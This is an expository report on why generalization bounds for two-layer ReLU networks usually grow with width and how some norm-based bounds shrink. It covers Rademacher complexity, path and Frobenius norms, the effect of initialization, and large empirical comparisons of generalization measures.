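# Generalization bounds that shrink as neural networks get wider: why they are rare and what explains them

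## What a uniform-convergence bound says, and why width was expected to worsen it

A generalization bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Most such bounds for neural networks get larger as the network gets wider, meaning as units are added to a layer, but in experiments wider networks often make fewer errors on new data. In a few results, nearly all for networks with one hidden layer or for very wide networks, the bound stays flat or falls as width grows. Comparing these results with the rest requires knowing what goes into a bound and how a guarantee for a whole set of networks comes to depend on the weights of a single one.

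### The network and its errors

The smallest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer. It turns an input x, a list of d numbers, into c scores, one for each class:

f(x) = V[Ux]₊

Here U is an h × d matrix of hidden weights, V is a c × h matrix of output weights, and [ ]₊ replaces every negative number with zero (the "ReLU" activation). Row uⱼ of U holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, and column vⱼ of V holds its outgoing weights. The width h is the number of hidden units. Excluding constant offsets, the network has h(d + c) weights. Papers call this network two-layer, depth-two or shallow; this report uses "two-layer network".

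The network predicts the class with the highest score. For an example with a known label, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer and a large one means a clear answer. Plain classification error charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Theorists usually work with a softer version, the ramp loss, which depends on a chosen threshold γ:

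- 1 if the margin is zero or negative
- 1 − margin/γ if the margin lies between 0 and γ
- 0 if the margin is γ or more.

With γ = 2, a correct answer with a margin of 0.5 has a ramp loss of 0.75. The ramp loss is never below the classification error, and it changes only slightly when the scores change slightly, whereas the classification error can jump from 0 to 1.

The test error L₀(f) is the probability that f misclassifies a new example. The empirical margin loss L̂γ(f) is the average ramp loss of f on the n training examples. The generalization gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data.

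### Uniform convergence and Rademacher complexity

If somebody fixed f before collecting any data, its training error would be an ordinary sample average, and it would lie within roughly 1/√n of the test error. A trained network is different, because the training algorithm chose its weights for doing well on that very sample. Uniform convergence gets around this by making a promise about every candidate at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, define the uniform convergence bound of a class of functions as the smallest ε with the following property: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, training loss and test loss differ by at most ε for all functions in the class simultaneously. The guarantee then covers whichever function the algorithm picks. (Their own argument is that this approach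 can fail altogether for some trained networks, a claim that comes up near the end.)

For a finite class, the price of covering everything is the logarithm of the number of functions. Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite class, so theorists need another measure of its size, and the usual one is Rademacher complexity. Take the n training inputs and toss a fair coin for each, giving random signs ξ₁, …, ξₙ, each +1 or −1. Then search the class F for the function whose outputs line up best with those signs, and average the result over all coin tosses:

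R(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of Σᵢ ξᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The signs are random noise, so a high value means the class contains functions that fit noise. A class with a single function scores 0, since its sum is as often negative as positive. A class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce every pattern of signs scores 1.

The standard bound, in the form that Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, use, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in the class:

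L₀(f) ≤ L̂γ(f) + 2R(ℓγ∘F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The symbol ℓγ∘F stands for the class of ramp losses that the functions in F produce.

The proof has two steps. The first replaces the test error with the error on an imaginary second sample of n examples. Swapping paired examples between the two samples changes nothing on average, so each difference between their errors can be given a random sign. Bounding the two samples' contributions separately then gives twice the Rademacher complexity. The second step uses the fact that changing one training example moves the worst deviation in the class by at most a constant divided by n. The worst deviation therefore rarely strays far from its average, and the square-root term bounds how far. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out a version of this argument in Lean,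 a language in which a computer checks every step.

With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.022 for every network. Width can therefore affect the bound only through the training loss and the Rademacher complexity.

### A worked example: linear functions

The complexity of linear functions takes three lines to compute, and bounds for networks reuse the same steps. Let F be the set of functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ whose weight vector w has length at most B.

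For fixed signs, the sum Σᵢ ξᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ equals ⟨w, Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ⟩. The best w points in the same direction as the vector Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ and uses its full length B, so

R(F) = (B/n) · E‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖.

An average is never larger than the root of the average square, so E‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ √(E‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖²). Multiplying out the square gives terms ξᵢξₖ⟨xᵢ, xₖ⟩. For i ≠ k the two signs are independent and the term averages to zero; for i = k the signs cancel and ‖xᵢ‖² remains. Hence

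R(F) ≤ (B/n) · √(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²) = B · (root mean square input norm)/√n.

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) uses a matching lower bound, which shows that this upper bound is at most √2 times the true value.

With n = 10,000 inputs of norm 1 and B = 5, the complexity is at most 5/100 = 0.05. For two classes with labels ±1, the margin is the label times the output, and the ramp loss changes at most 1/γ times as fast as the output, so the complexity of the losses is at most 0.05/γ. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the test error exceeds the empirical margin loss by at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.041 = 0.141. With B = 100, the complexity term alone is 2, so the bound is vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

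This bound does not depend on the number of weights. It is the same for inputs with ten coordinates or ten million, as long as the input norms and B stay the same. It depends on B and γ only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes this point about linear prediction generally, noting that without a limit on the norm, one could reach any margin by scaling up the weights.

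A two-layer network has two weight matrices, and several norms compete for the role of B:

- The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.
- The spectral norm ‖A‖₂ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. An h × h identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm √h, so the choice between the two can matter a great deal in a wide network.
- The distance from initialization, for instance ‖U − U⁰‖_F, is the norm of the trained weights minus the random weights U⁰ that training started from.
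- For a single hidden unit, Neyshabur and colleagues call βⱼ = ‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖, the distance its incoming weights moved, the unit capacity, and αⱼ = ‖vⱼ‖, the norm of its outgoing weights, the unit impact.
- The path norm adds up, over the hidden units, the size of the outgoing weights times the norm of the incoming weights, or times the distance they moved. With one output, the second version is Σⱼ αⱼβⱼ, and it never exceeds ‖V‖_F · ‖U − U⁰‖_F.

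### Why theorists expected width to hurt

The older way to measure capacity was to count weights. For networks of hard-threshold units, the number of examples needed for learning grows like S log S, where S is the number of weights, and S grows in proportion to h. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) describes how error should then change as units are added. Training error should fall. Test error should fall at first, because a larger network can represent the target better, and then rise once the network has enough capacity to fit chance patterns in the sample. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) quotes Geman and colleagues, who put the same expectation in statistical terms in 1992: "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units." Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance is how much the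 prediction changes from one training set to another.

The 2014 experiments contradicted this expectation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, yet test error kept falling as more were added. The paper also tests two natural explanations. To check whether larger networks simply represented the digits better, the experimenters relabelled all the data to agree with a small trained network, so that a small network could represent the labels perfectly. Test error still fell as units were added beyond the number needed for an exact fit. To check whether the data were too clean to provoke overfitting, they randomly changed five percent of the labels, and the trend persisted.

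In 2018 Neyshabur and colleagues ran the comparison over a much wider range. They trained two-layer networks, doubling the width from 8 to 32,768 hidden units, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, dropout or batch normalization. On both datasets 128 units were enough for zero training error, and test error kept falling for networks far wider than that. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a network with 128 units already has about 394,000 weights for 50,000 training images, and the widest has about 101 million. ResNet18, a deep convolutional network, behaved the same way when they increased its number of channels.

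Every network with more than 128 units has zero training error, so its generalization gap equals its test error. The gap therefore shrinks as h grows, and a bound that rises with h over this range ranks the networks in the wrong order.

The trend does not appear to come from the stopping rule. The 2018 runs stopped when the training loss reached 0.01, before reaching a minimum, but the 2014 runs showed the same trend after reaching zero loss on a slightly modified loss function that allows it. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) supports the trend with direct measurements, finding that bias and variance both decrease with width on MNIST and other datasets.

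However, the fall need not be steady. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) trained networks on noisy data generated by another network. Training too long did the most damage when the effective number of free parameters was about equal to the number of examples, and less damage in smaller or larger networks. So with noisy labels, the old expectation can hold up to a certain width and fail beyond it.

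### Three quantities that all go by the name of capacity

The standard bound is a theorem and holds at every width, so none of this contradicts it. But the experiments do rule out h as a measure of capacity for trained networks. Its replacement depends on which class of functions one puts into the bound, and three quantities are easy to confuse here.

The class of all two-layer networks of width h, with no limit on the weights, is contained in the class of width h + 1, because adding a unit with zero outgoing weights leaves a network's output unchanged. The Rademacher complexity of the class therefore never falls as h grows, and it reaches its maximum once the networks are wide enough to fit any labels on the training inputs. At that width, for each pattern of signs, some network has loss 1 on the examples with a plus and loss 0 on those with a minus, so the complexity of the losses is 1/2.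 The bound includes twice this complexity, which is 1, so it is vacuous. Networks of the size used in practice easily fit random labels, so the bound is vacuous for them.

Capping the norms instead, say with ‖V‖_F ≤ 5 and ‖U − U⁰‖_F ≤ 4 at every width, makes the class much smaller. Its complexity may then hardly depend on h, but it still cannot fall as h grows. A new unit that keeps its initial weights and has zero outgoing weights adds nothing to either norm, so the wider class again contains the narrower one, provided the old units have the same initial weights in both.

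The third quantity is computed from particular trained networks. One trains a network at each width h, measures its norms and uses them as the caps in the formula, so the caps change with h. As an invented example, let the complexity term be 2‖V‖_F‖U − U⁰‖_F/√n with n = 10,000. If training ends with norms 5 and 4 at width 100, and with norms 4 and 3 at width 10,000, the term falls from 0.40 to 0.24. It would stay at 0.40 if the caps were fixed at 5 and 4.

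A bound that falls with width is usually a bound in this last sense, as is the two-layer bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. The theorem supplies the formula, but the bound falls because of the norms that gradient descent reached with the particular data, initialization and stopping rule used. That fall needs a separate explanation.

### Using norms measured after training

Using a trained network's measured norms in the bound requires an extra proof step. The standard bound requires a class fixed before seeing the sample, but the trained network's norms depend on the sample. If the trained weights have a norm of 4.3, for example, one cannot simply apply the bound for the class with norms capped at 4.3.

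The remedy is to prove the bound in advance for a whole list of caps. In the linear example, let the caps be B = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and allow the bound for cap B to fail with probability δ/(B(B + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. After training, one uses the smallest cap that is at least the measured norm, which is B = 5 for a norm of 4.3. The complexity term is 0.10 as before, and the confidence term rises from 0.041 to 0.056 because δ/30 replaces δ inside the logarithm. Lei and Xie do this for the path norm, so their bound from the ordinary path norm contains the measured norm plus one and the logarithm of a product similar to B(B + 1).

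For one or two norms, this adds a negligible amount to the bound. But the class that Neyshabur and colleagues start from has separate caps αⱼ and βⱼ for every hidden unit, so the number of entries in a list that covers all the combinations grows exponentially with h. The logarithm of that number is proportional to h, which adds a term of order √(h/n) to the bound regardless of the trained network's norms.

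## How width enters the common bounds

A bound depends explicitly on width when its formula contains h, as in the √(h/n) term above. The dependence is hidden when the formula contains only norms but one of them grows with h in the networks people train.

Most of the standard bounds for two-layer networks share an outline. Apart from constants and logarithms, their complexity term is

Q · (input norm) / (γ√n)

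where Q depends on the weights. The table below compares Q across six bounds, for a fixed number of classes. Neyshabur and colleagues list five of them, and Lei and Xie add the path norm. The parameter count departs from the outline, because its bound is √(dh/n), with no input norm or margin.

| Bound | Q | How width enters | Growth of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | √(dh) | Explicit | √h |
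| Maximum row sums (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) | (largest row sum of U) × (largest row sum of V) | Hidden, in V | √h at initialization |
| Path norm, one output | Σⱼ αⱼ‖uⱼ‖ | Hidden, in the sum over units | √h at initialization |
| Product of Frobenius norms | ‖U‖_F · ‖V‖_F | Hidden, in U | √h at initialization |
| Spectral (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) | ‖V‖₂ · Σⱼβⱼ + ‖U‖₂ · ‖V − V⁰‖₁,₂ | Hidden, in the sum over units | √h if the units share a fixed total distance equally |
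| PAC-Bayes spectral (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2018) | √h · ‖V‖₂ · ‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖U‖₂ · ‖V − V⁰‖_F | Explicit | √h at a fixed distance |

A row sum here is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in one row. The norm ‖V − V⁰‖₁,₂ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of V − V⁰, which has one row for each class. As before, αⱼ is the size of unit j's outgoing weights and βⱼ is the distance its incoming weights moved in training.

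The simplest bounds depend on the parameter count. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, √(dh/n) is 2.0 at 64 hidden units and 45 at 32,768. The bound is therefore vacuous even at widths too small to fit the training data, and it loosens as width grows.

### The size of random initial weights

Several of these bounds use norms of the weights themselves, which include the random weights that training started from. Suppose each hidden weight starts as a normal random number with mean zero and variance 2/d. This is Kaiming initialization, a common choice for ReLU networks and the one Lei and Xie use. The matrix U⁰ has hd entries, so its squared entries add up to about hd · 2/d = 2h, and

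‖U⁰‖_F ≈ √(2h).

That is about 11 at h = 64 and 256 at h = 32,768, before any learning. The input dimension cancels out. An initial variance of σ²/d would give σ√h, which changes the constant but not the growth with h. Nagarajan and Kolter note that an earlier paper of theirs made the same point about trained networks, where the distance of the weights from zero grows at least as fast as √h but the distance from initialization does not grow with width.

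The spectral norm of U⁰ grows much less. For a random matrix of this kind, it is close to √2 · (1 + √(h/d)), which for CIFAR-10 inputs is 1.6 at 64 units and 6.0 at 32,768. It barely grows until h is comparable to d. The random starting weights therefore increase a bound that contains ‖U‖₂ less than one that contains ‖U‖_F.

The path norm shows how the initial weights get into a proof. Take a network with one output. The ReLU satisfies [ta]₊ = t[a]₊ for any t ≥ 0, so

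f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ[⟨uⱼ, x⟩]₊ = Σⱼ vⱼ‖uⱼ‖ · [⟨uⱼ/‖uⱼ‖, x⟩]₊

In the last expression every hidden unit has incoming weights of length 1. The network is a weighted sum of such units, and the absolute values of the weights in that sum add up to the path norm P = Σⱼ αⱼ‖uⱼ‖. The best match to a set of random signs is then at most P times the best match that any single unit can achieve. This leads to the bound that Lei and Xie state:

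R(F) ≤ 2P · (root mean square input norm)/√n

with P the largest path norm in the class. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives P ≤ ‖V‖_F · ‖U‖_F, which turns this into a bound with the product of Frobenius norms. The rescaling step works only for norms measured from zero, so this proof gives no way of subtracting the initial weights. Measuring from the initialization instead requires a different proof, which a later section gives.

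Under Kaiming initialization the output weights have variance 2/h, because each output has h inputs. Their average absolute value is then about 1.13/√h, and each hidden unit has incoming weights of length about √2. Adding over h units gives

P ≈ h · (1.13/√h) · √2 ≈ 1.6√h

or 13 at 64 units and 289 at 32,768. With inputs of norm 1, γ = 1 and n = 50,000, the term 2R in the standard bound is at most 0.23 for the narrow network and 5.2 for the wide one. If training left the path norm near its starting value, the bound would become vacuous at about 1,200 units.

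Yet the outputs of the untrained network have the same typical size at both widths. Each output is a sum of h contributions with random signs, which mostly cancel. The path norm and the Frobenius norms add up sizes and ignore signs, so they grow with width even though the outputs do not.

In the row-sum bound, the growth comes from the other layer, V⁰. Each row of U⁰ has d entries, and its row sum is about 1.13√d at any width, or 63 for CIFAR-10. The largest of the h row sums is slightly higher and increases very slowly with h. Each row of V⁰ has h entries, and its row sum is about 1.13√h, which is 9 at 64 units and 204 at 32,768.

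### Adding up distances unit by unit

The two spectral bounds in the table do subtract the initial weights, but they still grow with width. In the 2017 bound, the term that matters most is ‖V‖₂ · Σⱼβⱼ, which adds up the distances that the individual hidden units moved. The Frobenius distance ‖U − U⁰‖_F combines the same numbers as √(Σⱼβⱼ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σⱼβⱼ ≤ √h · √(Σⱼβⱼ²) = √h · ‖U − U⁰‖_F

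with equality when all units move equally far. Suppose that 10,000 hidden units have a Frobenius distance of 3. If one unit made the whole move, the sum is also 3. If every unit moved 0.03, the sum is 300, which is 100 = √10,000 times as much. Trained networks are closer to the second case: Neyshabur and colleagues found that the hidden layers learned in practice are usually dense, meaning that the change is spread over many units.

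The PAC-Bayes bound contains an explicit factor of √h. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise in its weights. They grow with the divergence between a prior distribution over the weights, fixed before training, and a posterior distribution, which may depend on the data.

1. Centre the prior on the initial weights U⁰ and the posterior on the trained weights U, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight in both. The divergence between them is ‖U − U⁰‖_F²/(2σ²), and the bound on the gap is roughly the square root of this divided by n. More noise therefore gives a smaller bound.
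2. The noise must not change the network's answers, or the result would say nothing about the original network. For an input x, the noise adds an independent random number of size about σ‖x‖ to the input of each hidden unit. Across h units, this is a vector of length about σ√h‖x‖.
3. The output layer stretches that vector by at most ‖V‖₂. Keeping the change in the scores below the margin γ requires σ to be at most about γ/(√h · ‖V‖₂ · ‖x‖).
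4. Substituting this value of σ into the first step gives √h · ‖V‖₂ · ‖U − U⁰‖_F · ‖x‖/(γ√n), up to a constant.

The √h appears because a wider layer accumulates more noise, so the proof must use less noise per weight. By the inequality above, the main term of the 2017 bound is never larger than the corresponding term here, and the two are equal when all units move equally far. For dense hidden layers, the explicit and hidden dependence on width are therefore roughly equivalent.

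Whether such a bound rises or falls in practice depends on how quickly each unit's movement shrinks as units are added. Suppose all units move the same distance, proportional to 1/hᵃ. Then ‖U − U⁰‖_F is proportional to h^(1/2 − a), and Σⱼβⱼ to h^(1 − a). For any a between 1/2 and 1, the Frobenius distance falls with width while the sum rises. The networks of Neyshabur and colleagues appear to be in this range, since the distance each unit moved shrank faster than 1/√h but the sum grew.

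### The measured curves

Neyshabur and colleagues evaluated the five older bounds on their list for two-layer networks with 64 to 32,768 hidden units, including all constants and logarithmic terms. They set γ to the 5th percentile of the training margins and, where a bound allows a reference point, used the random initial weights. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the bound based on parameter count rises across all widths, while the four norm-based bounds fall at first and then rise strongly. Test error keeps falling as width grows, so the norm-based bounds rank the networks correctly only at widths below the point where they start to rise.

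The size of the initial weights may explain why the product of Frobenius norms falls and then rises as width grows. In a narrow network, the trained hidden weights are almost orthogonal to the initial ones, so most of their length comes from training. In a very wide network, they are almost aligned with the initial weights. As an invented example, suppose training moves the hidden weights a distance of 30, at right angles to their initial values, at both widths. At 64 units, ‖U‖_F is √(128 + 900) ≈ 32, nearly all of it due to training. At 32,768 units, it is √(65,536 + 900) ≈ 258, nearly all of it due to the initial weights. If the distance moved shrinks as width grows, ‖U‖_F falls at first, then rises once the initial weights dominate.

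The 2017 spectral bound rises mainly because of Σⱼβⱼ. Its other term, ‖U‖₂ · ‖V − V⁰‖₁,₂, is smaller in the measurements. The choice between ‖V‖₂ and ‖V‖_F makes little difference to any of these curves. V has only c rows, so the two norms differ by a factor of at most √c, which is about 3.2 for ten classes.

The absolute values are far too large to guarantee anything, so the curves can show only whether a bound moves in the right direction. Neyshabur and colleagues write each bound as √(C/n) and plot the effective capacity C for CIFAR-10 on an axis marked from 10¹¹ to 10²⁰. Even a C of 10¹¹, with 50,000 examples, gives a bound of about 1,400 on an error rate, which cannot exceed 1. Up to about 1,000 hidden units, counting weights gave a smaller value than any of the norm-based bounds.

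Lei and Xie repeated the comparison in 2026 on two-class problems, using the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. They scaled every input to length 1, trained networks with up to 262,144 hidden units on MNIST and 131,072 on CIFAR-10, and used five random seeds. None of the older bounds they computed stayed below 1 in all settings. The conditions were fairly favourable for a norm-based bound, because two classes are easier to separate than ten and training was short. It stopped once the training error was below 0.1 or after a fixed number of epochs (20 on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10).

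### Two large comparisons

Both sets of curves come from two-layer networks that differed almost only in width. Two larger studies computed similar quantities for deep convolutional networks and varied several training choices at once.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, examined more than 40 measures. Some come from bounds, usually without the constants, and others from experiments. The main set of networks has 2,187 trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for each of seven settings: width (192, 384 or 768 channels per layer), depth, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimizer. Repeats and a second run on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

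To isolate width, they took three networks that differed only in width and checked whether a measure ranked them in the same order as their generalization gaps did. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. They averaged it over all combinations of the other six settings, so a good measure would have a high positive average.

| Measure | Width score, CIFAR-10 | Width score, SVHN |
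|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.171 | −0.048 |
| Spectral bound, distances from initialization | −0.231 | −0.080 |
| Spectral bound, distances from zero | −0.240 | −0.110 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.101 | 0.013 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.166 | −0.030 |
| Path norm | 0.178 | 0.061 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.269 | 0.268 |

Sharpness, in the last row, describes how small a change to the weights can noticeably raise the training error. In this version, the permitted change to each weight is proportional to the weight's size.

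The number of weights, in the first row, always rises with width, so its score of −0.171 means that the wider network in a pair had the smaller gap in about 59 percent of cases. On SVHN the figure is 52 percent, which is close to chance. The spectral bounds did worse than the weight count, ordering about 62 percent of pairs wrongly on CIFAR-10.

The differences in the generalization gap were also small. Jiang and colleagues tested an "oracle" that returns the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points. It scored only 0.36 on width, compared with 0.72 on depth. A low width score in this study therefore partly reflects how little the gap varied with width.

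The score for distance from initialization is harder to reconcile with the two-layer experiments. There, the distance falls as the network widens, but here its score is almost that of a quantity that always rises with width. Over all seven settings together, the distance also correlated negatively with the gap, and it still did in networks trained without weight decay. Unlike the two-layer networks, these are deep and use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Many also use dropout, which appeared to increase the norms. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, but the study does not separate their effects for width.

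Jiang and colleagues also warn against relying on experiments that change only one or two settings, such as width. Adding units may reduce both a norm and the generalization gap without the norm affecting the gap. The warning also applies to the measured curves of the two-layer bounds, including those that fall with width.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, and that an average can hide conditions under which a measure always fails. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, without dropout or weight decay, and tested 24 measures. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds for each configuration. The sign-error is the share of pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction of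 change, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They reported both the average and the worst sign-error over all comparisons.

When only width varied, the worst sign-error was close to 1 for all 24 measures, meaning that each measure was wrong almost every time for some pair of widths and some choice of the other settings. This is a strict test, and there was little data for it. Of 4,000 width comparisons, only 328 remained after they removed those in which the change in test error was too small to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 test images, their rule excludes pairs whose test errors differ by less than about two percentage points. They attribute the small changes to all their networks already having far more weights than necessary.

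The large comparisons also covered only small ranges of width. Dziugaite and colleagues varied the width from 200 to 400 channels, a factor of 2, and Jiang and colleagues varied it by a factor of 4. A norm that grows like √h increases by factors of 1.4 and 2 over these ranges, but by a factor of 23 between 64 and 32,768 hidden units. The comparisons are good evidence about many measures and settings, but weak evidence about width, because they cannot rule out a trend that becomes clear only over a much wider range.

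When results are averaged rather than judged by the worst case, both studies found that most measures predicted the effect of width poorly on CIFAR-10, while the path norm and a PAC-Bayes measure that allows for the size of each weight did better. The path norm's result is consistent with its √h growth in the first table because the comparisons use a different version. Dziugaite and colleagues define this version as the square root of the network's summed outputs when every weight is squared and the input is a vector of ones. For a two-layer network this gives √(Σⱼ αⱼ²‖uⱼ‖²). Under Kaiming initialization αⱼ² is about 2c/h and ‖uⱼ‖² is about 2, so the sum is about 4c at every width.

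This version therefore starts out independent of width. But the ordinary path norm can be √h times as large, so using the squared version in the bound above would bring back an explicit factor of √h. A quantity can rank networks of different widths well without giving a guarantee that improves with width, and Dziugaite and colleagues stress that the measures they test need not correspond to bounds.

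### Later work on the comparisons

Later papers have mostly refined how to score a measure. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that an overall rank correlation does not distinguish between the settings that produced the networks, so a measure can score well on a mixed collection for the wrong reasons. In an earlier example from Jiang and colleagues, a measure that uses only a network's depth, and is otherwise random, would score 0.362 overall but 0.11 when averaged setting by setting. The 2024 paper treats their setting-by-setting score as only a partial remedy. The width scores above are calculated setting by setting, so they are less open to the objection than the overall rankings.

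The comparisons also led to a competition on predicting the generalization gap, again scored by rank correlation. One entry, *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020), cautions that evaluating on few models can be misleading. It combines several simple measures, on the view that a measure of only one part of a model's structure might not predict the gap accurately.

*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) applied the worst-case approach of Dziugaite and colleagues to medical images. Measures based on path norms and flatness (the opposite of sharpness) were the most robust, some spectral measures were somewhat robust, and measures based on Frobenius norms were the least robust. This supports the relatively good results for path norms in the earlier studies, but it concerns changes in training conditions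 generally and does not show that any of these measures predicts the effect of width.

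## Why wider networks can fit the same data with smaller weights

A wider network can compute every function that a narrower one can, so the Rademacher complexity at fixed norm caps cannot fall as the width h grows. A bound can therefore fall with width only if the trained networks have smaller norms or larger margins, or if the caps or the scaling change with h.

Changing the scaling alone does little to tighten the bound. Suppose the output is (1/h) · V[Ux]₊, with fixed caps on ‖V‖_F and ‖U‖_F. The factor 1/h scales down both the complexity and the margins that the same weights produce, and the bound depends on their ratio.

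The same nesting explains how width can help a network fit the data. Let N(h) be the smallest norm with which a network of width h can give every training example a margin of at least 1. A network of width h + 1 can reproduce every solution of width h at the same norm by setting all the extra unit's weights to zero, and it also has new solutions, so N(h + 1) ≤ N(h). For the same reason, the largest margin that a network of norm 1 can achieve never falls as h grows. Combined with a capacity bound that does not contain h, this gives a guarantee that improves or stays level with width, provided training finds the solution with the smallest norm.

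### A capacity bound without h

The path-norm bound stated earlier is a capacity bound of this kind. Its four-step proof starts from the network written as a weighted sum of units, each of whose incoming weight vector has length 1. As before, P is the largest path norm in the class.

1. Fix the random signs and let S(u) = Σᵢ ξᵢ[⟨u, xᵢ⟩]₊ be the match that a single unit with incoming weights u achieves. The network's match is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is at most P · max |S(u)| over vectors u of length 1. A network can reach this value by putting its whole path norm on the best single unit. The complexity of the class is therefore exactly the same with one hidden unit as with a million.
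2. To remove the absolute value, use max |S(u)| ≤ max S(u) + max(−S(u)), with u now ranging over vectors of length at most 1. Flipping every sign turns one maximum into the other, so they have the same average. This step costs a factor of 2.
3. To remove the ReLU, hold all signs fixed except the first and average over its two values. The result contains the difference [⟨u, x₁⟩]₊ − [⟨u′, x₁⟩]₊, where u and u′ are the best vectors for the two signs. The ReLU never enlarges a difference, so replacing it with the identity cannot lower the maximum. The same replacement works for each of the other examples.
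4. What remains is the linear class from the worked example, with B = 1, and its best match averages at most √(Σᵢ‖xᵢ‖²).

Dividing by n gives

R(F) ≤ 2P · (root mean square input norm)/√n.

*Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) follows the same steps with normal random numbers in place of coin tosses. Its main version measures each unit's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values. For inputs with no coordinate larger than 1, the complexity is at most 2P√(2 ln d/n), so about 8P² ln d/ε² examples are enough to bring it down to ε. With P = 5, d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about 161,000 examples at any width.

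Many other norms do not give a bound that is independent of h. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) shows that capping (Σ|weight|ᵖ)^(1/p), taken over all the weights of a network, can control capacity independently of size only when p ≤ 2. For larger p, the output can grow with width while the norm stays fixed. For example, if a network has h identical units, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight of size h^(−1/p), the sum of the p-th powers is 2 at every width, but the output for an input of 1 is h · h^(−2/p) = h^(1 − 2/p). This is constant for p = 2, grows like √h for p = 4, and grows like h when the cap applies to each weight separately (p = ∞).

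The case p = 2 matters most in practice because weight decay, a common training penalty, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For a single unit, αⱼ² + ‖uⱼ‖² ≥ 2αⱼ‖uⱼ‖, with equality when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same size. Multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it can always make their sizes equal without changing the function. The smallest sum of squares over all such rescalings is therefore twice the path norm. In 2014 Neyshabur and colleagues described the same effect in an infinitely wide network, where weight decay on both layers amounts to penalizing the absolute values of the output weights.

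### Two data points

An example with two inputs shows when extra units lower the norm. Let x₁ = (1, 0) with label 1 and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with label −1, and suppose for now that the hidden weights are fixed, so that training chooses only the output weights v. The hidden units then act as fixed features. Let Φ be the matrix with one row for each input and one column for each unit, holding the units' outputs. Many choices of v may satisfy Φv = y, and the one with the smallest norm is

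v = Φᵀ K⁻¹ y, with K = ΦΦᵀ.

The smallest weight vector that fits the training data exactly has squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the vector of training labels and K is the Gram matrix of the features on the training inputs. Adding a feature with values φ on those inputs adds φφᵀ to K. This never increases yᵀK⁻¹y, which is consistent with the nesting argument.

Start with two units whose incoming weights are x₁ and x₂ themselves. Their values on the two inputs are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), so

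K = [1.36, 1.2; 1.2, 1.36].

Since Ky = 0.16y, the squared norm is 2/0.16 = 12.5, and the output weights are 2.5 and −2.5. The table shows the effect of adding more units to these two.

| Hidden units | Squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y | Squared norm × sum of squared features | Smallest path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 12.5 | 34 | 5 |
| The original two, each duplicated | 6.25 | 34 | 5 |
| The original two and one halfway between them | 12.5 | 54 | 5 |
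| The original two and two that each respond to one input | 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Duplicating both units splits each weight into two halves, whose squares add up to half the original square, so the squared norm halves. But the total size of the features doubles. The complexity bound for linear functions depends on the norm of the weights times the size of the features, which is the product in the third column and stays at 34. The path norm does not change either, so the apparent gain in the squared norm is purely an effect of scaling.

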